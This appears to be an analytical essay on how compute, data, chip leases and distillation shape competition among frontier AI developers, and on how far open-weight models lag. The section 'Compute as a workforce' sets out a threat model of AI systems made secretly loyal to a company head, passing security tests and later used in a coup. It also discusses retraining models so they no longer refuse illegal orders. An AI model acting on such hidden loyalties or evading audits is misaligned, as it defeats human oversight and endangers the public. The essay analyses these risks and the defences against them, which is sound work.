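FutureSearch concludes that data matters less than people think, because Anthropic had the best models and by far the least access to data. The same argument applies to compute, where Anthropic also came last. Across these five companies, model quality has a rank correlation of −0.3 with both data and compute, but 0.8 with talent, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

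Anthropic has a large effect on these numbers. Without it, the correlations for data and compute both rise to 0.4. The rankings are also one person's judgement, and a company's good models can easily raise that person's opinion of its researchers. They do show that a company can lead for a while without having the most data or the most compute. Anthropic's models were still in the top two places on Artificial Analysis's index in August, the month SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor.

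FutureSearch's data ranking mostly covers data that companies collect through their own products, such as Google's Search and YouTube or Meta's social networks. It leaves out data that developers pay specialists to make. Anthropic can also collect some records of programmers at work through Claude Code, its coding tool that competes directly with Cursor, without buying another company.

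## 2023 to 2026: who owns the chips, who uses them, and how well compute predicts capability

FutureSearch ranked Anthropic last of five companies for compute, but its ranking resembles one based on chip ownership. Anthropic owns very few chips and rents a great many, so a fairer comparison would count the chips each company can use.

Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. The five largest hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million H100s, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs, the chips Google designs itself, provided almost 4 million of that. Chinese companies together held just over 5%.

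Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many each maker sold, mainly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half among them. It then checks the result against each company's investment. It raised Meta's share from about 11% to 13% at this stage, because 11% would have meant that Meta spent a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips in 2025, when it was investing heavily in AI.

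According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion simple operations a second and Amazon's Trainium2 chip can perform 1,299 trillion, so a Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100. These are theoretical peak speeds, and a chip's actual performance depends on the task.

### How much compute each developer uses

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. They cover research, training and answering users.

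| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The figure for OpenAI is fairly reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its compute drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used this to estimate how many chips it had. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar number, 1.64 million. The range for SpaceXAI is the narrowest because SpaceX describes its data centres in securities filings.

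Epoch AI based its figure for Anthropic on a guess by a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI multiplied this by roughly 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller fleet. But Anthropic uses cheaper chips and may have added many of them late in the year.

For Google and Meta, the hard part is estimating how much of their compute goes to frontier AI. About half of Google's goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or about 46% of the total. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running, so DeepMind's share would be almost 1.6 million. For Meta, Epoch AI assumes a roughly even split between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements, an estimate it calls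 "vibe-sy".

The resulting order is only partly reliable. OpenAI almost certainly had more compute than Anthropic, and SpaceXAI probably had the least. But DeepMind could have had more than OpenAI, and Meta more than Anthropic.

The best estimates for the five developers add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then, but some were not yet installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were working if installation takes three months, which gives the five developers a 38% share. If installation takes six months, the working total falls to about 12 million and their share rises to 51%. But Google and Meta would then also have had fewer working chips, and accounting for this lowers the five developers' total to about 5.6 million, or 47%. The rest of the world's compute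 probably ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and scientific software, among other things.

Leading developers can therefore expand by outbidding other users, without waiting for chipmakers to build more factories, but this may not last. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. At those rates, two developers that together had a fifth of the world's compute would have two-fifths in two and a half years and about four-fifths within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply of new chips, and chip owners would be in a stronger position to choose between them.

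The order of the five has probably changed. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. SpaceX has also become a very large owner of chips. 凤凰网's *Anthropic要跑？* (2026) ("Is Anthropic leaving?") cites an estimate by the bank Nomura that SpaceX has been Nvidia's biggest customer since the middle of the year. SpaceX isn't one of the five hyperscalers, so their 71% share may not have kept rising.

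### What an owner could refuse

An owner may rent out chips because it can't use them well itself. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of communication delays and mismatched chips. SpaceX kept training its next model, Grok 5, at the newer Colossus II, according to a SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes.

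The lease has since grown. In May Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October it had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity in December. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), compared the two companies' filings and found that the June terms let either company give 90 days' notice to end the lease after the first three months, but that now neither can give notice until early 2027.

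The table lists the SpaceX lease alongside Anthropic's contracts with three cloud companies, as reported by Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | Exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | No cancellation unless Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
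| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | No cancellation except for a breach by Microsoft or capacity it hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice, from January or March 2027 |

Refusing a new contract is the easiest way for an owner to withhold chips. Amazon doesn't have to sell Anthropic more than it has promised, and Anthropic's needs are growing fast. An owner can also deliver late. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers are also competitors and could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Microsoft said in October that some of the chips it rents from others were arriving later than planned. Anthropic can cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, but it would still be without the chips.

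Taking back chips that a tenant is already using is harder. SpaceX would have to break its contract to do so today, and it can't lawfully leave until spring 2027. The loss would be serious for Anthropic. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly half of the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure. SpaceX probably provides a smaller share of Anthropic's computing than of its spending, since Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic pays a large premium for Colossus.

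SpaceX would suffer as well. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay it $9.3 billion a quarter, almost two-thirds of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it could easily find other customers because frontier compute was so scarce. That may be less true after a year in which SpaceX has added so much capacity. In November, unconfirmed posts claimed that Anthropic would stop renting after mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take the compute back but that he expected the opposite, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) ("Musk responds to talk that Anthropic may not renew its SpaceX compute").

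Even Google, the largest owner of AI chips, has agreed to rent about 110,000 more from SpaceX for $920 million a month starting in October 2026. If these are Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent, more than three times what Epoch AI assumes Meta paid on long contracts in late 2025. Part of the difference may reflect a shorter commitment, but an owner with chips ready to use can clearly charge a lot for them.

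Rental income may also lead an owner to stop building its own models. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that renting to those two companies now provides more than half of SpaceX's revenue, while Musk has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine. In the third quarter, before Google's lease began, Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, and SpaceX's whole AI business for about 52%.

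The cloud companies' investments in Anthropic give them less influence than their chips do. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, the company's non-voting shares belong mainly to strategic business partners. A trust whose members have no financial stake will choose most of the directors.

Anthropic is also trying to make a refusal less damaging. It has built software that spreads work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It has begun arranging its own data centres, which partners will run for it and which will cost $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

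### A regression on 809 models

Commitments of this size make sense only if more compute reliably produces better models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to separate the effect of compute from methods that all developers share and from a "secret sauce" that only one developer has. Their equation, with the main result filled in, is:

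ln[y / (1 − y)] = a + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult set of exam questions, corrected for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, C is training compute, and a is a constant. The period term captures methods that spread through the whole field, and the developer term captures an advantage shared by one company's models. The last term captures what remains specific to a single model.

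Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2. A model that scores 50% has even odds, so its odds would rise to 2.2 to 1 and its score to 2.2 / 3.2 = 69%. Another tenfold increase would raise the score to 83%. Gains in percentage points shrink near the top, so a model at 90% would reach only 95% with ten times the compute.

Between the first and last periods, methods shared across the field had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. The developer effects can be converted into compute in the same way, and the table compares each large developer with small ones.

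| Developer | Effect on log-odds | Standard error | Equivalent compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 60.5 |
| 01-AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |

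Nvidia and Microsoft got far more out of their compute than small developers did. The results for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies that matter most at the frontier, are too imprecise to be useful. OpenAI's estimated multiplier is 10, but the data are compatible with values from about 0.2 to more than 500. Efficiency also varied among models from the same company. After adjusting for developer and date, large developers' models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

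Compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. The much higher figure for the frontier, 80 to 90%, comes from breaking down the predicted scores of two models, Llama 2 70B (the best in the first period) and GPT-4.5 (the best in the last). Compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

Between those two models, the top score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Additional compute contributed 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency by OpenAI's standards subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead at the frontier without better access to compute.

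Efficiency mattered much more for weaker models. The compute that large developers needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, with shared and proprietary methods contributing about equally.

### What the regression can't separate

Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a model trained on more text counts as having used more compute. A developer who splits a tenfold increase in compute evenly between the two uses about three times as many parameters and three times as much text. The 88% therefore measures the combined effect of a larger model and more data, and can't be used to estimate what chips would have achieved without the additional text.

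Better data, unlike more data, doesn't count as compute. The effect of good datasets appears in the developer effect if a company always has them, and in a model's own term if the company used them only for that model. Mertens and colleagues explicitly include high-quality datasets in the "secret sauce". They also include teacher models, so a small model can look efficient because its developer used the compute on a larger one.

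The coefficient of 0.79 is also an average over mostly small models. For the larger half of the big developers' models, it is only 0.47, so ten times the compute would raise a score from 50% to 61%. At that rate, GPT-4.5's additional compute would explain about two-thirds of its improvement over Llama 2, whereas a coefficient of 0.79 would predict a larger improvement than the actual one.

GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate, because OpenAI didn't publish it. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model and compute still mattered most. But they put DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8 operations, apparently by counting all its parameters. Counting only the parameters it uses for each token gives 3.3 × 10^24, about a nineteenth as much. With the lower figure and the same coefficient, compute would explain only about a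 quarter of DeepSeek-V3's improvement over Llama 2. That fraction is rough, because correcting every model that uses only some of its parameters for each token would also change the coefficient. Still, this check supports the main result much less than it seems to.

The regression also leaves out most of what has happened since. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they lacked data on the compute those models use while answering. When those models were included, progress at the frontier appeared less dependent on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. Developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning since March 2025. Exams such as MMLU-Pro mostly test what a model learned in pretraining, so they can't measure how much human feedback improved its behaviour.

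### The ranking by compute and the ranking by models

The table compares Epoch AI's order for compute use at the end of 2025 with FutureSearch's order for models in early 2026.

| Developer | Compute used | Models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | 4 |

The rank correlation is 0.5, compared with −0.3 on FutureSearch's own compute ranking. Counting the chips that companies use, including rented ones, makes compute look considerably more important. But five companies are too few to prove much, because random rankings would agree at least this well more than a fifth of the time. The result also depends on uncertain estimates. If Meta had slightly more compute than Anthropic, the correlation would drop to 0.1. It would rise to 0.6 if DeepMind had more than OpenAI.

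Anthropic does not fit the pattern of more compute producing better models, because it had better models than OpenAI with about two-thirds as much compute. PitchBook (2026) reported in June that Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One reason may be how the two companies used their chips. OpenAI used about half its compute to answer users in 2025, while Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training. OpenAI probably still had more compute for research, but the gap was smaller than the gap in total compute.

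Meta was less capable than its compute would predict. It had almost a million H100-equivalents for frontier AI, but Epoch AI described it in May 2026 as still spending heavily to catch up. Much of that compute was new, and a company can buy chips faster than it can build a research team that uses them well.

SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five, yet its Grok 4.6 matched OpenAI's best model on Artificial Analysis's index in August. Timing explains part of this, because SpaceXAI's compute for its own use nearly doubled from the end of 2025 to the middle of 2026, when it reached about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI also had Cursor's data. Google's models trailed Grok on the same index in July, although DeepMind had much more compute than SpaceXAI at the end of 2025.

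These mismatches contradict Mertens and colleagues less than they seem to. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. If its training runs were also 1.5 times as large, the regression predicts that a score of 50% would rise only to 53%. Differences in data or research skill could easily outweigh that. But a developer with a thousandth of OpenAI's compute would score about 9% where OpenAI scored 50%. Compute seems to be a good guide to which companies can compete at the frontier, but not to which of them is ahead.

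### Compute as a workforce

Once AI can do most jobs, whoever controls compute could also control a workforce. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three routes to power. Loyal AI systems could replace soldiers and officials. The head of an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to him, pass security tests and later carry out a coup from inside the armed forces. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to design weapons, break into computers, plan strategy and persuade people.

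The supply of chips limits how many AI workers a leader can run, because each working copy of a model needs hardware. If an AI system able to do an official's job needed ten H100-equivalents (an invented figure), OpenAI's supply at the end of 2025 would be enough to run about 174,000 of these systems. A leader with that many human staff would have to worry that some would refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist.

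One reason for doubt is that many AI companies don't fully control their chips. If the head of OpenAI or Anthropic attempted a coup, Microsoft or Amazon could cut off access to the data centres. But the owner would first have to notice, and it can more easily measure how heavily its chips are used than what they are used for. This protection is also much weaker at Google and SpaceX, which own most of the chips their laboratories use. Anthropic's plan for its own data centres would give its competitors less power over it, but would also mean that fewer outsiders could stop it.

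Competition is another obstacle, because OpenAI had only about 28% of the five developers' combined compute and the others could run comparable AI systems in defence. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that automated AI research could end this balance by giving one company a huge lead. The likelihood of this depends partly on how much adding AI researchers speeds up research when the number of chips for experiments stays the same.

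A coup also needs physical force. AI can't replace soldiers until armies have robots that can do soldiers' work and have put AI in charge of those robots, and a legislature could restrict both. Governments can also act directly against a company, as the United States did against Anthropic in June 2026. But neither safeguard helps much if the person attempting the coup already runs the government.

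Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers enforce rules against such misuse, check models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several independent institutions. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Training a model to refuse illegal orders would help only if the leader couldn't quietly retrain it. Outside auditors could look for signs of retraining, but they would need access to the model's weights and enough compute to test it, and for now the companies largely decide whether they get either.

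## 2023 to 2026: developers with less compute follow close behind

The companies with the most chips control frontier AI only as long as others can't copy what they make. In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, argued in an internal memo that others could copy it. He titled the memo "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI", using the investor Warren Buffett's word for an advantage that keeps competitors away. According to Fortune (2023), Sernau thought Google was losing its edge to open-source projects such as LLaMA, the Meta model that had leaked earlier that year, rather than to OpenAI.

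Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo that May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that they and the other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called the memo the most interesting writing about language models he had seen in a while. If Sernau was right, chips would give a developer only a short lead, however much human feedback contributed.

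### Copying ChatGPT's style

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a small model could match ChatGPT by learning from ChatGPT's answers. The researchers collected tens of thousands of conversations that users had already posted online, without paying OpenAI, and used them to train models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

About 70 crowd workers compared an imitation's answers to 255 requests with ChatGPT's, and rated the imitation's answer as good or better about 70% of the time. But on tests of factual knowledge, exam questions and programming, the imitations did no better than before they were trained on ChatGPT's answers, and sometimes worse. When asked how two reinforcement learning methods differ, the best imitation copied the form of ChatGPT's answer, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got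 the content completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise or much time can easily miss such mistakes.

Imitation worked much better on the narrow task of answering factual questions. ChatGPT generated about 6,000 questions and answers about facts from Wikipedia, and a model trained on them came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on similar questions. Copying everything ChatGPT could do would have taken far more training data. Starting from a larger pretrained model helped much more than training on more conversations, so Gudibande and colleagues advised open developers to build better pretrained models, which takes compute.

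For a while, events also contradicted Sernau. SemiAnalysis combined four tests into a score on which the best model of each period gets 100. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models did not close that gap until July 2024. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had scored 94.1, almost level with GPT-4o at 95.5. The open models that caught up came from companies that could afford their own pretraining.

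### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). The developer collects questions about whatever it wants the student to learn, sends them to the teacher, and removes bad answers using automatic checks or an AI grader. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, as in pretraining.

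A developer that has the teacher's weights can copy more than a customer can. If the teacher gives "river" a probability of 60%, "stream" 30% and "canal" 10%, the developer can train the student on all three probabilities, whereas a customer may see only the word the teacher produced.

Models became more useful as teachers for other models once they wrote out their reasoning. DeepSeek's R1, which learned to reason mainly through automatic grading of its answers, was the teacher for several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table gives scores from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

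| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME: competition mathematics | MATH: mathematics problems | GPQA: graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

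The largest student learned much more than R1's style. Distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, about 27 times as many as Gudibande and colleagues' largest dataset. By the usual rule, training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, roughly a four-thousandth of the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain R1's underlying model. But Alibaba had already pretrained the student, and the smallest student did badly on the hardest problems. Gudibande and colleagues were right in 2023 that a student needs a good base, though they were too pessimistic about what a good base could learn.

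### The human work inside the answers

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They then trained a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters on the resulting 10,750 examples. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers short of chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and can keep training on it.

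Those answers also draw on human work that OpenAI paid for, including comparisons, worked examples and grading rules. Zhu and Kang assumed a price of $100 an item, at which specialists would have charged $500,000 to write 5,000 answers. Gudibande and colleagues were sceptical of imitation but thought it could spare a developer with a strong pretrained model the cost of annotated data. Their experiment suggests that what human feedback adds to a model is easier to copy than what compute adds, since the imitations picked up ChatGPT's style, which feedback had done much to shape, but missed most of its knowledge.

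Distillation weakens the position of people who make training data. A specialist can refuse to work for a second developer, but that developer may still train its model on the outputs of one she helped the first developer train. Distillation also undermines the argument that exclusive data will preserve capability gaps between AI companies. A competitor that can't buy a dataset can recover some of its benefit by training on the outputs of a model that was trained on it.

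### The American accusation and China's reply

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale since late 2024. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu). China dismissed the accusation within a day, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026).

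The two governments had already discussed the matter privately in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to train competing models.

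One American official said Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The published evidence can't settle this. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's separate figures on campaigns against Claude measure how much distillation matters across China's AI industry. A count of suspicious requests shows that companies tried to copy a model, but it doesn't measure how much their own models improved as a result.

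Hsiao (2026) notes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, as Cursor did with Kimi. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave followers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

### Competing with a tenth of the compute

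Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's lead over them was even larger. A developer with so much less compute can invent better methods, reproduce the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs. Each of these narrows the capability gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one.

Invention probably doesn't explain why developers with less compute follow close behind. A shortage of chips pushes developers to find savings, and DeepSeek found several. But most of a developer's compute goes on experiments, so a company with more chips can test more ideas. It can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

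Reproducing other people's methods can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. However, a follower has to work out what the leader did and then train a new model. This might take three months, during which the leader keeps improving. Leaders can also read the followers' papers and hire their staff.

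Distillation helps followers most because, unlike the leader, they have a stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens, but other improvements contributed. People preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though smaller models often do worse on knowledge-heavy questions.

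Epoch AI therefore concluded in April 2026 that developers with a tenth of the compute probably couldn't compete fully at the frontier. Three months later Moonshot released Kimi K3. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, called it "a true frontier model" built with "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic and OpenAI have. This seriously challenges Epoch AI's conclusion, but one model's rank on release doesn't show that Moonshot can stay at the frontier.

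### How many months behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it, using an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

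Other estimates use broad indexes or particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several, including Barry's estimate for cyberattack skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made its own estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

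| Date | What the estimate measures | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Broad index of capability | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| May 2026 | The same index, models since January | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | Epoch AI | about 7 months |
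| October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Broad index, best open-weight model | Raschka | 3 months |
| December 2026 | Broad index, best American open-weight model | Raschka | 6 months |

Broad indexes give the shortest lags, but they may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for tests they have seen, and distilled models may be especially prone to this.

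The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day each day since. Every estimate counts from a closed model's public release, although its developer may already have had that model, or a better one, for months.

The gap shows no clear trend. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind on release in 2024, R1 was 130 days behind in 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Kimi K3 looks like a sudden leap because the US government's testing centre had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind as recently as April 2026. America still had a lead, about as long as it had been at some points in the previous two years, so Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), went too far.

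### Cheaper training helps leaders too

Even without copying, followers would catch up with any given model because training keeps getting cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the relationship in two steps:

operations = f_h(dollars)

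performance = f_a(operations)

Here f_h is the number of operations a given sum buys, which rises as chips improve, and f_a is the performance those operations produce, which rises as algorithms improve. Both improvements have an access effect, meaning that a given level of performance costs less over time and more developers can afford it. They also have a performance effect, meaning that the same budget produces a better model, which benefits the richest developer as well.

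Pilz and colleagues cite findings that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 a year, or tenfold in 22 months.

In the regression on 809 models, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.2. At that rate, if a follower spends $100 million on training and its model scores 50% on an exam, the model of a leader who spends $1 billion would score 69%.

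| | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 69% |
| After 22 months, same budgets | 69% | 83% |
| After 22 months, leader spends $10 billion | 69% | 91% |

The follower now has capabilities that only the leader could develop before (the access effect), but the leader's capabilities have also improved (the performance effect). With constant budgets, the gap shrinks from 19 points to 14, but only because scores can't exceed 100%. If the leader also spends ten times as much, the gap grows to 22 points. Pilz and colleagues expected leaders to increase their spending in roughly this way and to keep more of their improvements secret. They expected followers to catch up fully only where better performance stops being useful, as with software that reads handwritten digits.

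The follower in this example is 22 months behind, a much longer lag than that of real open-weight models. Distillation could account for much of the difference. If it made the follower's compute three times as effective, the lag would fall to about 11 months. If it made it five times as effective, the lag would fall to six or seven months.

A comparison of two real models gives a similar result. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, just below the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much compute to train. At the rates above, ordinary progress over that time would explain less than a factor of two of the difference, leaving a factor of about six for distillation, good data, skilful engineering and error. The error could be large, since Epoch AI calls its compute estimate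 for GPT-5 speculative.

### What a few months are worth

If danger begins at some fixed level of ability, such as being able to break into ordinary company networks, a lag of a few months only delays it. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses first, using the best closed models. Some of that time has already passed. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier. An attempt cost about $46, compared with $85 for the closed model. Safeguards did little to stop the open models AISI tested.

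According to Epoch AI, by October Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Uren (2026) thinks powerful hacking abilities can no longer be confined to people with good intentions.

That may be premature for the most powerful models. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If they do, nobody can take the ability back, because an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could not reach every copy. In fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence, a few months' warning might not help much.

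The same lag matters far more when being first is decisive. Pilz and colleagues give trading and lawsuits as everyday examples, because the side with a slightly better model can win everything at stake. The extreme case is a coup, which Forethought fears. A company or leader with the only AI systems able to plan and carry one out might need them for just a few weeks, in which case an equally capable open model would arrive too late.

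Automated research could also make each month of lead matter more. At the rates in the example above, six months of progress makes training about twice as efficient. If AI made the leader's research five times as fast (an invented figure), the leader would make two and a half years of progress in six months, and its training would become about 24 times as efficient. A follower still six months behind would then be much further behind in ability. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the speed-up from AI was perhaps noticeable but not yet large enough to change the competition.

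### What could stop the followers

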